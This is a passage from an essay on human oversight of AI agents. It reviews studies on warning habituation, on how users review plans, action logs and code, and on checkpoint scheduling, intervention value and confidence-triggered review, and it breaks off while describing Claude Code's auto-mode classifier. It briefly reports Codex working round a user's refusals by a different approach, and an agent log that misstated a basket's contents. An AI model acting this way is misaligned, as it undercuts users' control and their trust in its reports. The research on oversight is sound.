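Brain scans show that people's attention to a repeated warning declines quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that. In an earlier study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity also declined for repeated images of ordinary software, but more steeply for security warnings. They concluded that habituation results from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

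The researchers also tested "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time. These held people's attention better, in the scanner and in an experiment that tracked mouse movements. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for longer, over a working week. Attention partly recovered overnight when no warnings appeared, but not enough to offset the overall decline. Four variations of a warning were enough to sustain attention.

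The researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with app permission warnings. By the end, people heeded the standard warnings much less, while their response to warnings that changed in appearance fell more slowly and remained high. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that changing the appearance led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

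Agent prompts probably cause worse habituation than these warnings. A browser shows a malware warning only when it has evidence of danger, and it advises the user to leave. Claude Code in Manual mode also asks for approval of routine commands, without advising the user either way. According to Anthropic, developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, and almost every approval is harmless.

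Changing how an agent prompt looks might also help less. It could make users look at the command again, but they would still need to understand it and remember what they had asked the agent to do. In the invoice example, a user who read every word of the short prompt would still not know what was in report.csv.

Refusing an agent's request may also have less effect than turning back at a browser warning, which keeps the person from reaching the site. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped requesting permission and continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach was still consistent with the refusals.

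## What users catch when they review plans, action logs and finished work

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but that figure doesn't show whether the rejected plans were the flawed ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared people's trust in plans with the plans' quality. In the study, 248 online participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. Three of the assistant's plans were flawed and three were correct. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models in current agents.

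Some participants could edit the plans and others could not. The 127 who could not edit distrusted flawed and correct plans at the same rate, about 13% of the time, so their trust gave no information about whether a plan was sound.

Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable. The flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still led to the right result about three times out of four. But the unedited plan for exchanging currency never did, and no more than 20% of these participants distrusted it. The user had asked for two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Both transactions appeared in the plan, so comparing it with the request was not enough to reveal the flaw. Participants also had to remember the one-action limit, which a tutorial had explained.

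When participants could edit the currency plan, the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing also made correct plans worse: their average quality fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, and the success rate for setting an alarm fell from about 92% to 78%. A model in which users only approve or reject plans does not account for this harm. A company that lets users edit plans would have to measure how often edits make a correct plan worse.

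The trip plan was correct, but the assistant usually selected an itinerary that didn't match the request, which participants could not have caught by reviewing the plan. The success rate was 3% to 6% when the assistant carried out the plan by itself, and 22% to 23% when participants approved or corrected each action. Even with that check, more than three quarters of participants ended up with the wrong trip.

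Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% when participants controlled neither stage and 56% when they controlled both, a difference too small to mean much. People who edited plans also found the work more demanding and more frustrating.

### Watching the agent work

Plans can still improve a run without making users better at catching errors. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The agent took fewer problematic actions with the plan-based strategies, but users' success at stopping or correcting such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. In the terms used earlier, working from a plan seems to raise R, the share of work that is correct before the check,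 more than it raises the catch rate d.

Chen and colleagues also found that having the controls to intervene wasn't enough. People had to recognise, while the agent was working, when their judgment was needed.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied dark patterns, which are deliberately hard-to-recognise designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box for sharing personal data that is already ticked. The researchers built 16 websites with one manipulation each. Twenty-two participants each completed eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent, so letting the video continue counted as approval and skipping the rest counted as an objection.

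Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped with 14 of the 16 manipulations. Their figures show that avoidance rose for ten, stayed at 100% for four, and fell for two. Much of the avoidance was also due to the agent, Operator, which had avoided 11 of the manipulations without help in an earlier test. The other five are better evidence of how users performed, because Operator stopped at those and asked the user what to do.

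| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, but the pause seems to have worked well for a ticked box or an odd question, both visible on the page. It worked poorly when the page hid the relevant fact or when the request looked normal. One participant who accepted compulsory registration explained that some websites require an account to post.

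Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognising it. They stopped the agent at its first unexpected move, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The experiment did not penalise them for stopping the agent. A participant who stopped every recording would have avoided nearly every manipulation but completed no tasks. Avoidance rates, like catch rates, therefore need to be read alongside false rejections.

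Supervision also tended to narrow people's attention to the product the agent had selected, so they ignored the rest of the page. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. If Ines watched her agent select the Bellecour, she might check the hotel's price and location carefully but never look at the cheaper hotel below it.

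### When the log is wrong

In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most participants said they would want to do other work while the agent ran and come back to review the result. All three studies used Magentic-UI, which shows a log of the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

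One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket. A participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. The browser view beside the log showed the true contents, but the participant had checked the agent's work against the agent's own account.

In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got to the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened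 to be watching at the right moment.

Some participants noticed a problem and accepted it. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website for the aquarium prices, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that a list contained only five of the six relevant recipes and accepted it as good enough, which may be sensible for recipes. Some of the errors that researchers count as missed are therefore errors that users noticed and chose not to correct.

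### Shorter summaries

Participants found the log long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries to go with it. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written explanation with links to screenshots. The specification display was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. In the second study, 12 people used each display to judge three finished answers, two of which were wrong.

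| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1% | 91.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52.2% | 83.3% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65.2% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, so the order could partly reflect which errors were easier to find, but the participants' explanations support it. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they could have followed a similar one themselves. A flowchart makes this judgment easy, but an agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still get one of them wrong. For example, Ines's agent looked up the policy, compared hotels and booked one near the meeting, but made a mistake in one of those steps.

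Participants liked the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One said that only the specification display showed what the agent could not find, and that the other two displays suggested confidence where "there really wasn't any". But participants found it hard to connect the checklist to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full log more often than they did with the other displays.

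The third study tested an interface that linked the checklist to the log, highlighted the relevant text and screenshots, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

The share of correct verdicts rose from 73% with the ordinary log to 77% with the new interface, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counts worked out from the paper's averages show that the whole improvement came from the right answers. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either tool, but they mistakenly rejected 2 of 24 right answers (8%) with the log and none with the new interface.

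People found errors faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer, compared with 271 with the log, though the uncertainty range for this difference includes zero. They were also more confident with the new interface, and the increase was largest when they were wrong. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the log. This comparison is based on only 11 mistakes with each, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero.

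The checklist may have caused some of this misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's account, so a requirement received a green tick if the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. A real product would often have to rely on the agent's account too. In Ines's case, "within travel policy" would have a tick and a link to the passage that gives the limit as €190. She could follow the link, find the figure the agent had used, and become more certain.

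In ordinary use, the catch rate might be lower than 54% with either interface. Participants had a browser, and many used it to repeat the research themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort for everyday tasks. Half of the answers were wrong, so participants also had more reason to look for errors than users of a good agent would.

### Code that passes its tests

Reviewers can check a program by running it, which they can't do with a hotel summary. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used programs to study how people check finished work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. Two others had a visible failure, where the code failed the automatic checks and a comment explained the problem. The remaining two had a silent defect, where the code passed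 the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

Participants had to pass the automatic checks before they could hand in their work, so they couldn't ignore a visible failure. They knew that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Reviewers resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher for the defects they resolved than for those they missed (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). A team that relied on reviewers to say when they were unsure would have learned of few of these misses.

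People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of 5, on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were of little use for comparing different people, because someone who generally claimed to be thorough didn't necessarily check more than someone who didn't.

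Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The longer time probably includes repairing the code, so some of it may be a result of finding the defect, not the reason they found it. Spending more time wasn't enough by itself. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on a class timetable task, but only one of 12 resolved the defect. They averaged 6.1 minutes on a billing task, and nine of 12 resolved it.

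Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents showed no relationship to how many defects participants resolved. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that the less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. This is a problem because an agent lets people produce code they couldn't have written and can't easily evaluate.

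The code was also short. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), its 17 developers also gave their agents relatively small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards. Neither study shows how well people review the result of a long run.

### Where the checking broke down

In the billing task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To fix the defect this way, a participant had to think of refunds as a risk, run a suitable test, understand the result and correct the code.

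Dissanayake and colleagues traced every attempt through these stages. The table shows where the 43 unsuccessful ones ended.

| How far the participant got | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not one that the defect affected | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
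| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness explains few of the misses. In 34 of the 43 misses, that checking never produced any evidence of the defect. When it did produce evidence, participants recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. Reviewers' main difficulty was therefore knowing what to look at, and a product that showed them the right evidence might achieve more than one that urged them to be careful.

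Many participants passed this difficulty back to the agent by asking it to check its code or handle edge cases. An agent may well find a defect this way, but if it has misunderstood a requirement, it can write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and the user learns very little from seeing them pass. One participant instead noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements mentioned them. "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed," the participant said.

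Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks more often produced evidence of the defect (57% of tasks, up from 42%), and they interpreted it better. The improvement may have come from the feedback or just from practice. Users of a real agent seldom get such feedback, because a silent defect may not come to light for months, if ever.

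### After a visible failure

An obvious mistake might also make people more careful with the next task. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. They suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success can undo the effect.

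The evidence for this is weak. Only six people had the correct task in between. The study's overall figures also imply one more success after a visible failure than these two counts include. If that success belonged to the smaller group, the comparison would be 12 of 24 against two of 11, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects that came after a visible failure in the same half of the session (40%) as on those that came before one (39%).

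If the effect is real, a good agent's rare mistakes might do little to keep users attentive. If the agent makes one obvious mistake in every 50 bookings, that mistake would sharpen the user's attention for the next booking, but perhaps for none of the 48 after that.

### Finding, locating and repairing an error

The studies use different definitions of success, so their percentages can't be placed on one scale.

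| Study | What participants had to do | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Judge a plan, and in some groups edit it or control its execution | A correct opinion of the plan, or a correct final result |
| Tang and colleagues | Let the agent continue or object | Not falling for the manipulation |
| Chen and colleagues | Supervise the agent and intervene | Fewer problematic actions, or a successful intervention |
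| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Say whether an answer was correct | The right verdict |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Make the code meet its requirements | No silent defect left |

A participant can reach the right verdict without knowing what is wrong. In the supervision study, people could object because the agent had skipped the small print, without ever finding out what it said. Locating an error means tracing it to a particular step or claim, and repairing it also requires the correct value. The three people who noticed that the aquarium price was an estimate had located the error but couldn't repair it. In the coding study, participants recognised at least 30 silent defects by running tests and repaired 26 of them that way.

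In the formula for approved work, the catch rate requires only that the user reject faulty work. A rejection is enough to stop a payment, but the agent's second attempt is more likely to succeed if the user can also say what was wrong.

False rejections are also hard to compare because their consequences differ. In the third Magentic-UI study, rejecting a correct answer was plainly a mistake. A programmer who rewrites correct code in a style they prefer loses some time but may be happier with the result. In the study by He and colleagues, a participant who edited a good plan could turn it into a bad one, which is worse than a rejection.

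### The errors people recognise

People caught errors most reliably when something on the screen was obviously out of place. In the study of manipulative websites, 70% of those working alone noticed and removed an extra item that a shop had added to their basket, since they knew they wanted one product and the basket showed two. Only 20% coped with the site that disguised relevant information, because several of them scanned the page for anything that stood out and found nothing.

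Errors without a visible cue are harder to catch, but people can still catch them if they have evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The billing defect produced no error message, but anyone who tried a charge and an equal refund would know from ordinary experience that the total should be zero. This may be why nine of 12 people found it. In the timetable task, the code merged back-to-back classes. A merged block of time looks normal, so participants had to spot the mistake in the code or think to test a class that started exactly when another ended.

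In Ines's booking, only the wrong dates conflict with what she already knows. A list of assumptions would make this error even easier to catch, since it could include the line "arrival the evening before, not stated in the request".

Because the refund condition is missing, she has nothing to compare unless the prompt includes an image of the booking page or an entry such as "refund terms: not found". The agent might leave out that entry if it never looked for the terms. The old price limit wouldn't appear in a list of assumptions, because the agent found it in a company document and treated it as a fact.

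## When an agent should stop and ask

Confirming every step of a run takes a lot of the user's time, but if the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything the agent does after it. To look for a compromise, Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

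Participants mostly handled errors the same way. They checked whether the current state was correct. If it was wrong, they went through the history from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They then told the agent what to correct, and it redid that step and the ones after it. The researchers built a model of this routine that places checkpoints to minimise the expected time.

### Placing checkpoints to save time

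In the model, each step has its own probability of success, and once a step fails, everything after it is wrong until the user intervenes. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time from then on is

T(i, j) = confirm + Pr(steps i+1 to j all succeed) · V(j) + Σ Pr(first error is at step m) · [diagnose steps i+1 to m + redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)]

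The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all j, and it is zero once the user has verified the last step. After an error at step m, the user knows the steps before m are right, so the calculation resumes from m − 1, and the corrected step can fail again. Zhou and colleagues leave out the time spent explaining corrections. The user has to correct every error at some point, so this time doesn't affect where the checkpoints should go.

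The formula can be solved backwards from the last step, a technique called dynamic programming. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with five steps that have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Each confirmation takes one unit of time, as does each step that the user diagnoses or the agent redoes. Once the user has verified step 4, the only remaining check is after step 5:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 · (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives V(4) ≈ 1.53

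From step 3, the next check could come after step 4, with an expected time of 2.96, or after step 5, with an expected time of 2.39. The later check has the lower expected time, so V(3) is 2.39. Repeating this comparison for each earlier step, back to the start, gives the full schedule.

| Last verified step | Best time for the next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |
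| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| Step 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks after step 2 and again at the end. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is only 49%, so without the early check the agent would often build three more steps on a mistake. The chance that the last three all succeed is 65%, and another check among them would take more time than it saved. This schedule takes an expected 7.51 units of time, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. These totals leave out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

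The best number of checkpoints depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step task, the best plan has a checkpoint after nearly every step if steps succeed 70% of the time or less. Above 80%, the number of checkpoints falls quickly, and at 99% only the final one remains.

### The schedule in a user study

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent, which let the researchers control its speed and errors. Each participant did three kinds of task, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

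| Task | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Time saved by checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling an online shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they only had to consider the most recent steps. Afterwards, 81% said they preferred the checkpoints and 15% a single check at the end.

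The saving depended on where the error was. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. This favours checking early, since in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the median error began 18% of the way through. But the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run, so a user at an early checkpoint would often have to recognise an error before it had any obvious effect.

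The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Both trials in each comparison contained an error, but at the assumed success rates about a third of runs would have none, and checkpoints only add time to error-free runs. The agent's own working time also made up 78% of the time in the study. A user who does something else while the agent works gains less from shortening that time and loses more from each interruption.

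The success rates also came from weaker agents than today's. Zhou and colleagues estimated them from test runs and noted that they fit agents completing about 30% of multi-step benchmark tasks. The desktop agent in the CURA experiments solved 80% of its tasks. If each task had 12 steps, its success rate per step would be about 98%, and the model would place very few checkpoints at that rate.

### When a check misses the error

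The model assumes that a user who checks the work can tell whether it is correct. In the first study, however, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, so they caught at most 87.5% of errors.

In the five-step example, the work has a 49% chance of being correct when it reaches the user's check after step 2. The table shows the probability that work is correct once it passes that check, for different catch rates, assuming the user never rejects correct work.

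| Catch rate | Work is correct after a passed check | All five steps are then correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 87.5% | 88% | 58% |
| 50% | 66% | 43% |

A missed error also makes later diagnosis harder. If the final result is wrong, the user starts looking at step 3, because they have already approved steps 1 and 2. They may correct a later step and leave the original mistake in place. To account for this, the model would need a catch rate for each possible checkpoint, which might be higher when there are fewer steps to review.

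### What an interruption would change

A schedule that only minimises time treats every error as one the agent can fix by redoing work. Zhou and colleagues suggest also accounting for other factors, such as money and risk. If the last of the five steps is a payment that takes 20 units to reverse instead of one, the same calculation keeps the check after step 2 and adds another after step 4, just before the payment.

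More generally, the decision to interrupt should depend on how much the interruption would improve the outcome. Lin and colleagues express this as the intervention advantage, a quantity they take from Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*:

A(h) = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h]

Here h is the history of the run so far and U is the utility of the outcome, including any loss from intervening. Interrupting is worthwhile if A(h) is positive.

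Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. Suppose each has a 10% chance of happening. A wrong file wastes €0.20 of the user's time, and a misdirected email costs €200. Asking takes €0.50 of the user's time, and the user catches half of the errors. All these figures are invented. Leaving needless rejections aside, the advantage of asking is

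- for the file, 0.10 × 0.5 × €0.20 − €0.50 = −€0.49
- for the email, 0.10 × 0.5 × €200 − €0.50 = €9.50

The agent should ask before sending the email but not before opening the file, although the risk of error is the same. Asking is worthwhile for the email whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.5%, but it is never worthwhile for the file, even if the agent is certain to open the wrong one.

This reasoning is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could wait, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz argued that such a system should act on its own only if acting has a higher expected utility than doing nothing.

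The system can choose between acting, asking and doing nothing by comparing their expected utilities. Suppose opening the calendar has a utility of 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, while doing nothing has a utility of 0.4 if the user wants the calendar and 0.9 if not. Without the option of asking, the system should act when the probability that the user wants the calendar is above 60%. If asking is also an option, with a utility of 0.9 if the user wants the calendar and 0.7 if not, the system should do nothing below about 29%, ask between 29% and 88%, and act above that. If questions become more annoying, the range in which the system should ask gets narrower.

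### When high risk is not a reason to intervene

Some runs will probably fail whatever the agent does. Zhang and colleagues tested two small models on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. They replayed a run to a chosen point, then tried each option: continuing, handing the task to an expert solver, or quitting. When the estimated risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Both kinds of case occurred at every level of estimated risk, so no risk threshold could separate them.

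Zhang and colleagues reduced the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it were no better, because recalibrating did not change how the score ranked the runs. When they trained the predictor to estimate the utility of handing over instead of the chance of failure, the average loss relative to the best option fell from 0.513 to 0.094.

They also tested a system trained this way on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when needed. The system handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. A system triggered by the risk of failure handed over 48%, and only 37% of all tasks succeeded. The benefit was small on two sets of questions where the only intervention was for the same model to check its own answer. None of the interventions involved a person, whose answers would be harder to predict and who can't be asked the same question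 repeatedly to collect training data.

An intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that criticise an agent's work in progress. If a critic rescues a share r of failing runs and disrupts a share s of successful ones, it helps on average only when the probability of failure is above s / (r + s). For example, a critic that rescues 20% and disrupts 10% helps only if more than a third of runs would otherwise fail. Even in favourable conditions, the critics raised success rates by only about one to three percentage points.

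The same condition could apply to users. People who edited an assistant's plans, for example, repaired a few bad ones but made some good ones worse. As agents become more reliable, r must be larger or s smaller for it to be worth inviting a correction.

### Questions triggered by uncertainty

The simplest rule is for an agent to stop when its confidence falls below a threshold. Lin and colleagues trace this to a rule Chow published in 1970. If the penalty for stopping is a fixed fraction λ of the penalty for an error, the agent should continue only when its confidence is at least 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2, it stops when its confidence is below 80%.

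The rule applies the same penalty to every stop, but asking is useful only if the user is likely to know better than the agent. If an agent has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong technical setting and the user has a 40% chance, asking makes an error more likely. Lin and colleagues point out that help is most useful before an irreversible action, so a warning has to be early enough to act on as well as accurate.

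A threshold can also come from past cases. KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, sets its threshold this way, using a method called conformal prediction, and asks for help when more than one action passes. Suppose a developer has 99 past cases in which the right action is known. They take the planner's score for the right action in each case and use the tenth-lowest as the threshold. In a new case of the same kind, the right action will pass with a probability of at least 90%. If the threshold were 0.20 and Ines's agent scored one night at 0.55 and two nights at 0.45, both options would pass and it would ask her. If the scores were 0.97 and 0.03, only one night would pass and the agent would go ahead without asking.

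The guarantee covers one decision at a time. If each of ten decisions has a 5% chance of excluding the right action, the chance that at least one excludes it can be as high as 50%. Lin and colleagues describe later methods that address this. One, by Kotte (2026), sets the cut-offs for all stages of a pipeline together so that the guarantee covers them jointly. Other methods from 2026 filter the messages that agents send each other, or decide when to act or defer within a limited budget. But an agent's earlier choices influence which decisions it faces later, so new cases may not resemble the ones used to set the cut-offs.

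An agent that tests its own uncertainty after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Some statistical methods limit the overall false alarm rate no matter how often the agent tests. They accumulate evidence over time and raise an alarm only when it reaches a set threshold. A threshold of 20, for example, keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. Lin and colleagues consider it an open problem to construct such a measure of evidence for agent runs.

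Detecting uncertainty helps only if the agent acts on it. Lin and colleagues mention a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and others in which robots often went ahead despite uncertainty about their surroundings. The models may have detected the uncertainty, but the part of the system that chose the actions didn't use it.

### Asking for information and asking for approval

An agent can ask Ines to clarify a fact she knows ("Do you arrive on the 11th or the 12th?") or to approve a booking ("Shall I book two nights from 11 May?"). When the agent asks for approval, Ines has to notice that the dates are wrong, and if she is busy, she may approve the booking without checking them. She can't answer the clarifying question without thinking about when she arrives.

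Clarifying questions help only with doubts the agent already has, but a request for approval can in principle expose an error the agent never suspected, as long as the prompt includes the relevant detail. The two also belong at different points in a run. A question about dates is most useful before the agent searches for hotels, whereas approval of a payment has to wait until there is something to pay for.

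Asking the user works better for clearing up an ambiguous request than for filling in facts the agent lacks, because the user may not know them either. Ines can say when her train arrives, but she may know no more than the agent about which price limit is in force.

In decision theory, an agent can choose between possible questions by comparing their value of information, which is the expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer minus that of the best action without it. Suppose the agent considers one and two nights equally likely. Booking one night too many wastes €178, and booking one too few costs €100 to fix. Without asking, the agent should book one night, at an expected loss of €50. An answer from Ines would remove that loss, so the question is worth €50, far more than a few seconds of her time.

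Lin and colleagues also describe a method by Deng and others (2026) that picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the user's intent, and asks it only if the reduction justifies the interruption. However, an answer can remove as much uncertainty as another and be much less useful. The agent may be just as unsure whether Ines would rather have a room facing the street or the courtyard. Her answer would also remove one bit of uncertainty, but it would be worth almost nothing if she doesn't care much which room she gets.

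### How much review a reliability target requires

A company that wants a certain level of reliability can work out how many cases people would have to review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated this for 16 agent systems on 750 audits of medical records. In one kind of audit, the agent had to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave a verdict and a confidence score, and if the score was below a threshold, the case went to a clinician.

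Let c be the share of cases accepted without review, a the share of those that are correct, and aₕ the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c · a + (1 − c) · aₕ

Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold that meets the target at the lowest cost, then test it on cases they haven't used before. A threshold qualifies only if the lower confidence bound for R, not just the average, reaches the target.

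Without review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, getting 72.8% and 72.5% of audits right. But reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of audits with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. A hospital using GPT-5.4 would therefore have to review 96 more of every thousand audits.

In an invented example, two agents are each right 72.5% of the time, and each sends the 30% of cases with the lowest confidence to reviewers, who get 90% of them right. The first agent's confidence is informative: only 40% of its low-confidence answers are correct, compared with about 86% of the rest. Review raises its reliability to 87.5%. The second agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so review raises its reliability to only 77.8%.

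The amount of review needed also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they were always right, sending them a random 13% of Sonnet 5's cases would raise the expected reliability to 76%. The actual required share is higher, partly because the confidence bound adds a safety margin, and reviewers' mistakes raise it further. Chatrath and colleagues allow an assumed reviewer success rate where none has been measured, and their method can also calculate the lowest rate at which an arrangement would still qualify. A company could compare that minimum with its own reviewers' success rate, which should be measured on the cases the threshold selects because those may be harder than average.

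### When the trigger is overconfident

If an agent is overconfident by about the same amount everywhere, the company can raise the threshold. Errors that the agent makes with full confidence are a more serious problem, because no reasonable threshold will flag them for review.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings, 200 of them wrong, and asks the user about the 100 it is least confident about. Fifty of those are wrong, and the user catches 25 of them.

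| When the agent asks | Prompts | Errors caught | Errors missed at a prompt | Errors with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For every booking | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Only when in doubt | 100 | 25 | 25 | 150 |

If the agent asks only when in doubt, the user catches one error for every four prompts instead of one for every ten, but only 12.5% of all errors. People may also be better at catching errors when they see fewer prompts and a larger share of them contain errors. Even a user who caught every error they were asked about would stop only 50 of the 200 errors, so improving the prompt can't make up for a poor trigger. Users who come to see the lack of a question as a sign that all is well may also check the other bookings less.

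Overconfidence distorts the intervention advantage in the same way. In the email example, asking has an advantage of €9.50 when the chance of a wrong recipient is 10%. If the agent puts that chance at 0.1%, it calculates an advantage of −€0.40 and sends the email without asking.

Ines's agent would not have asked about any of its three errors, because it registered no uncertainty at those steps. A rule requiring approval for every payment would still have made it stop, because the rule doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

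## Automatic review and reversible actions in place of a prompt

Requiring approval for every payment produces few prompts, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands a day, and people catch few of the dangerous ones. Developers have therefore tried having a second model review actions in the user's place, and making actions easier to undo so that an error that gets through does less harm.

### How auto mode reviews an action

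Claude Code's auto mode first applies any permission rules the user has written. It then approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks each one.

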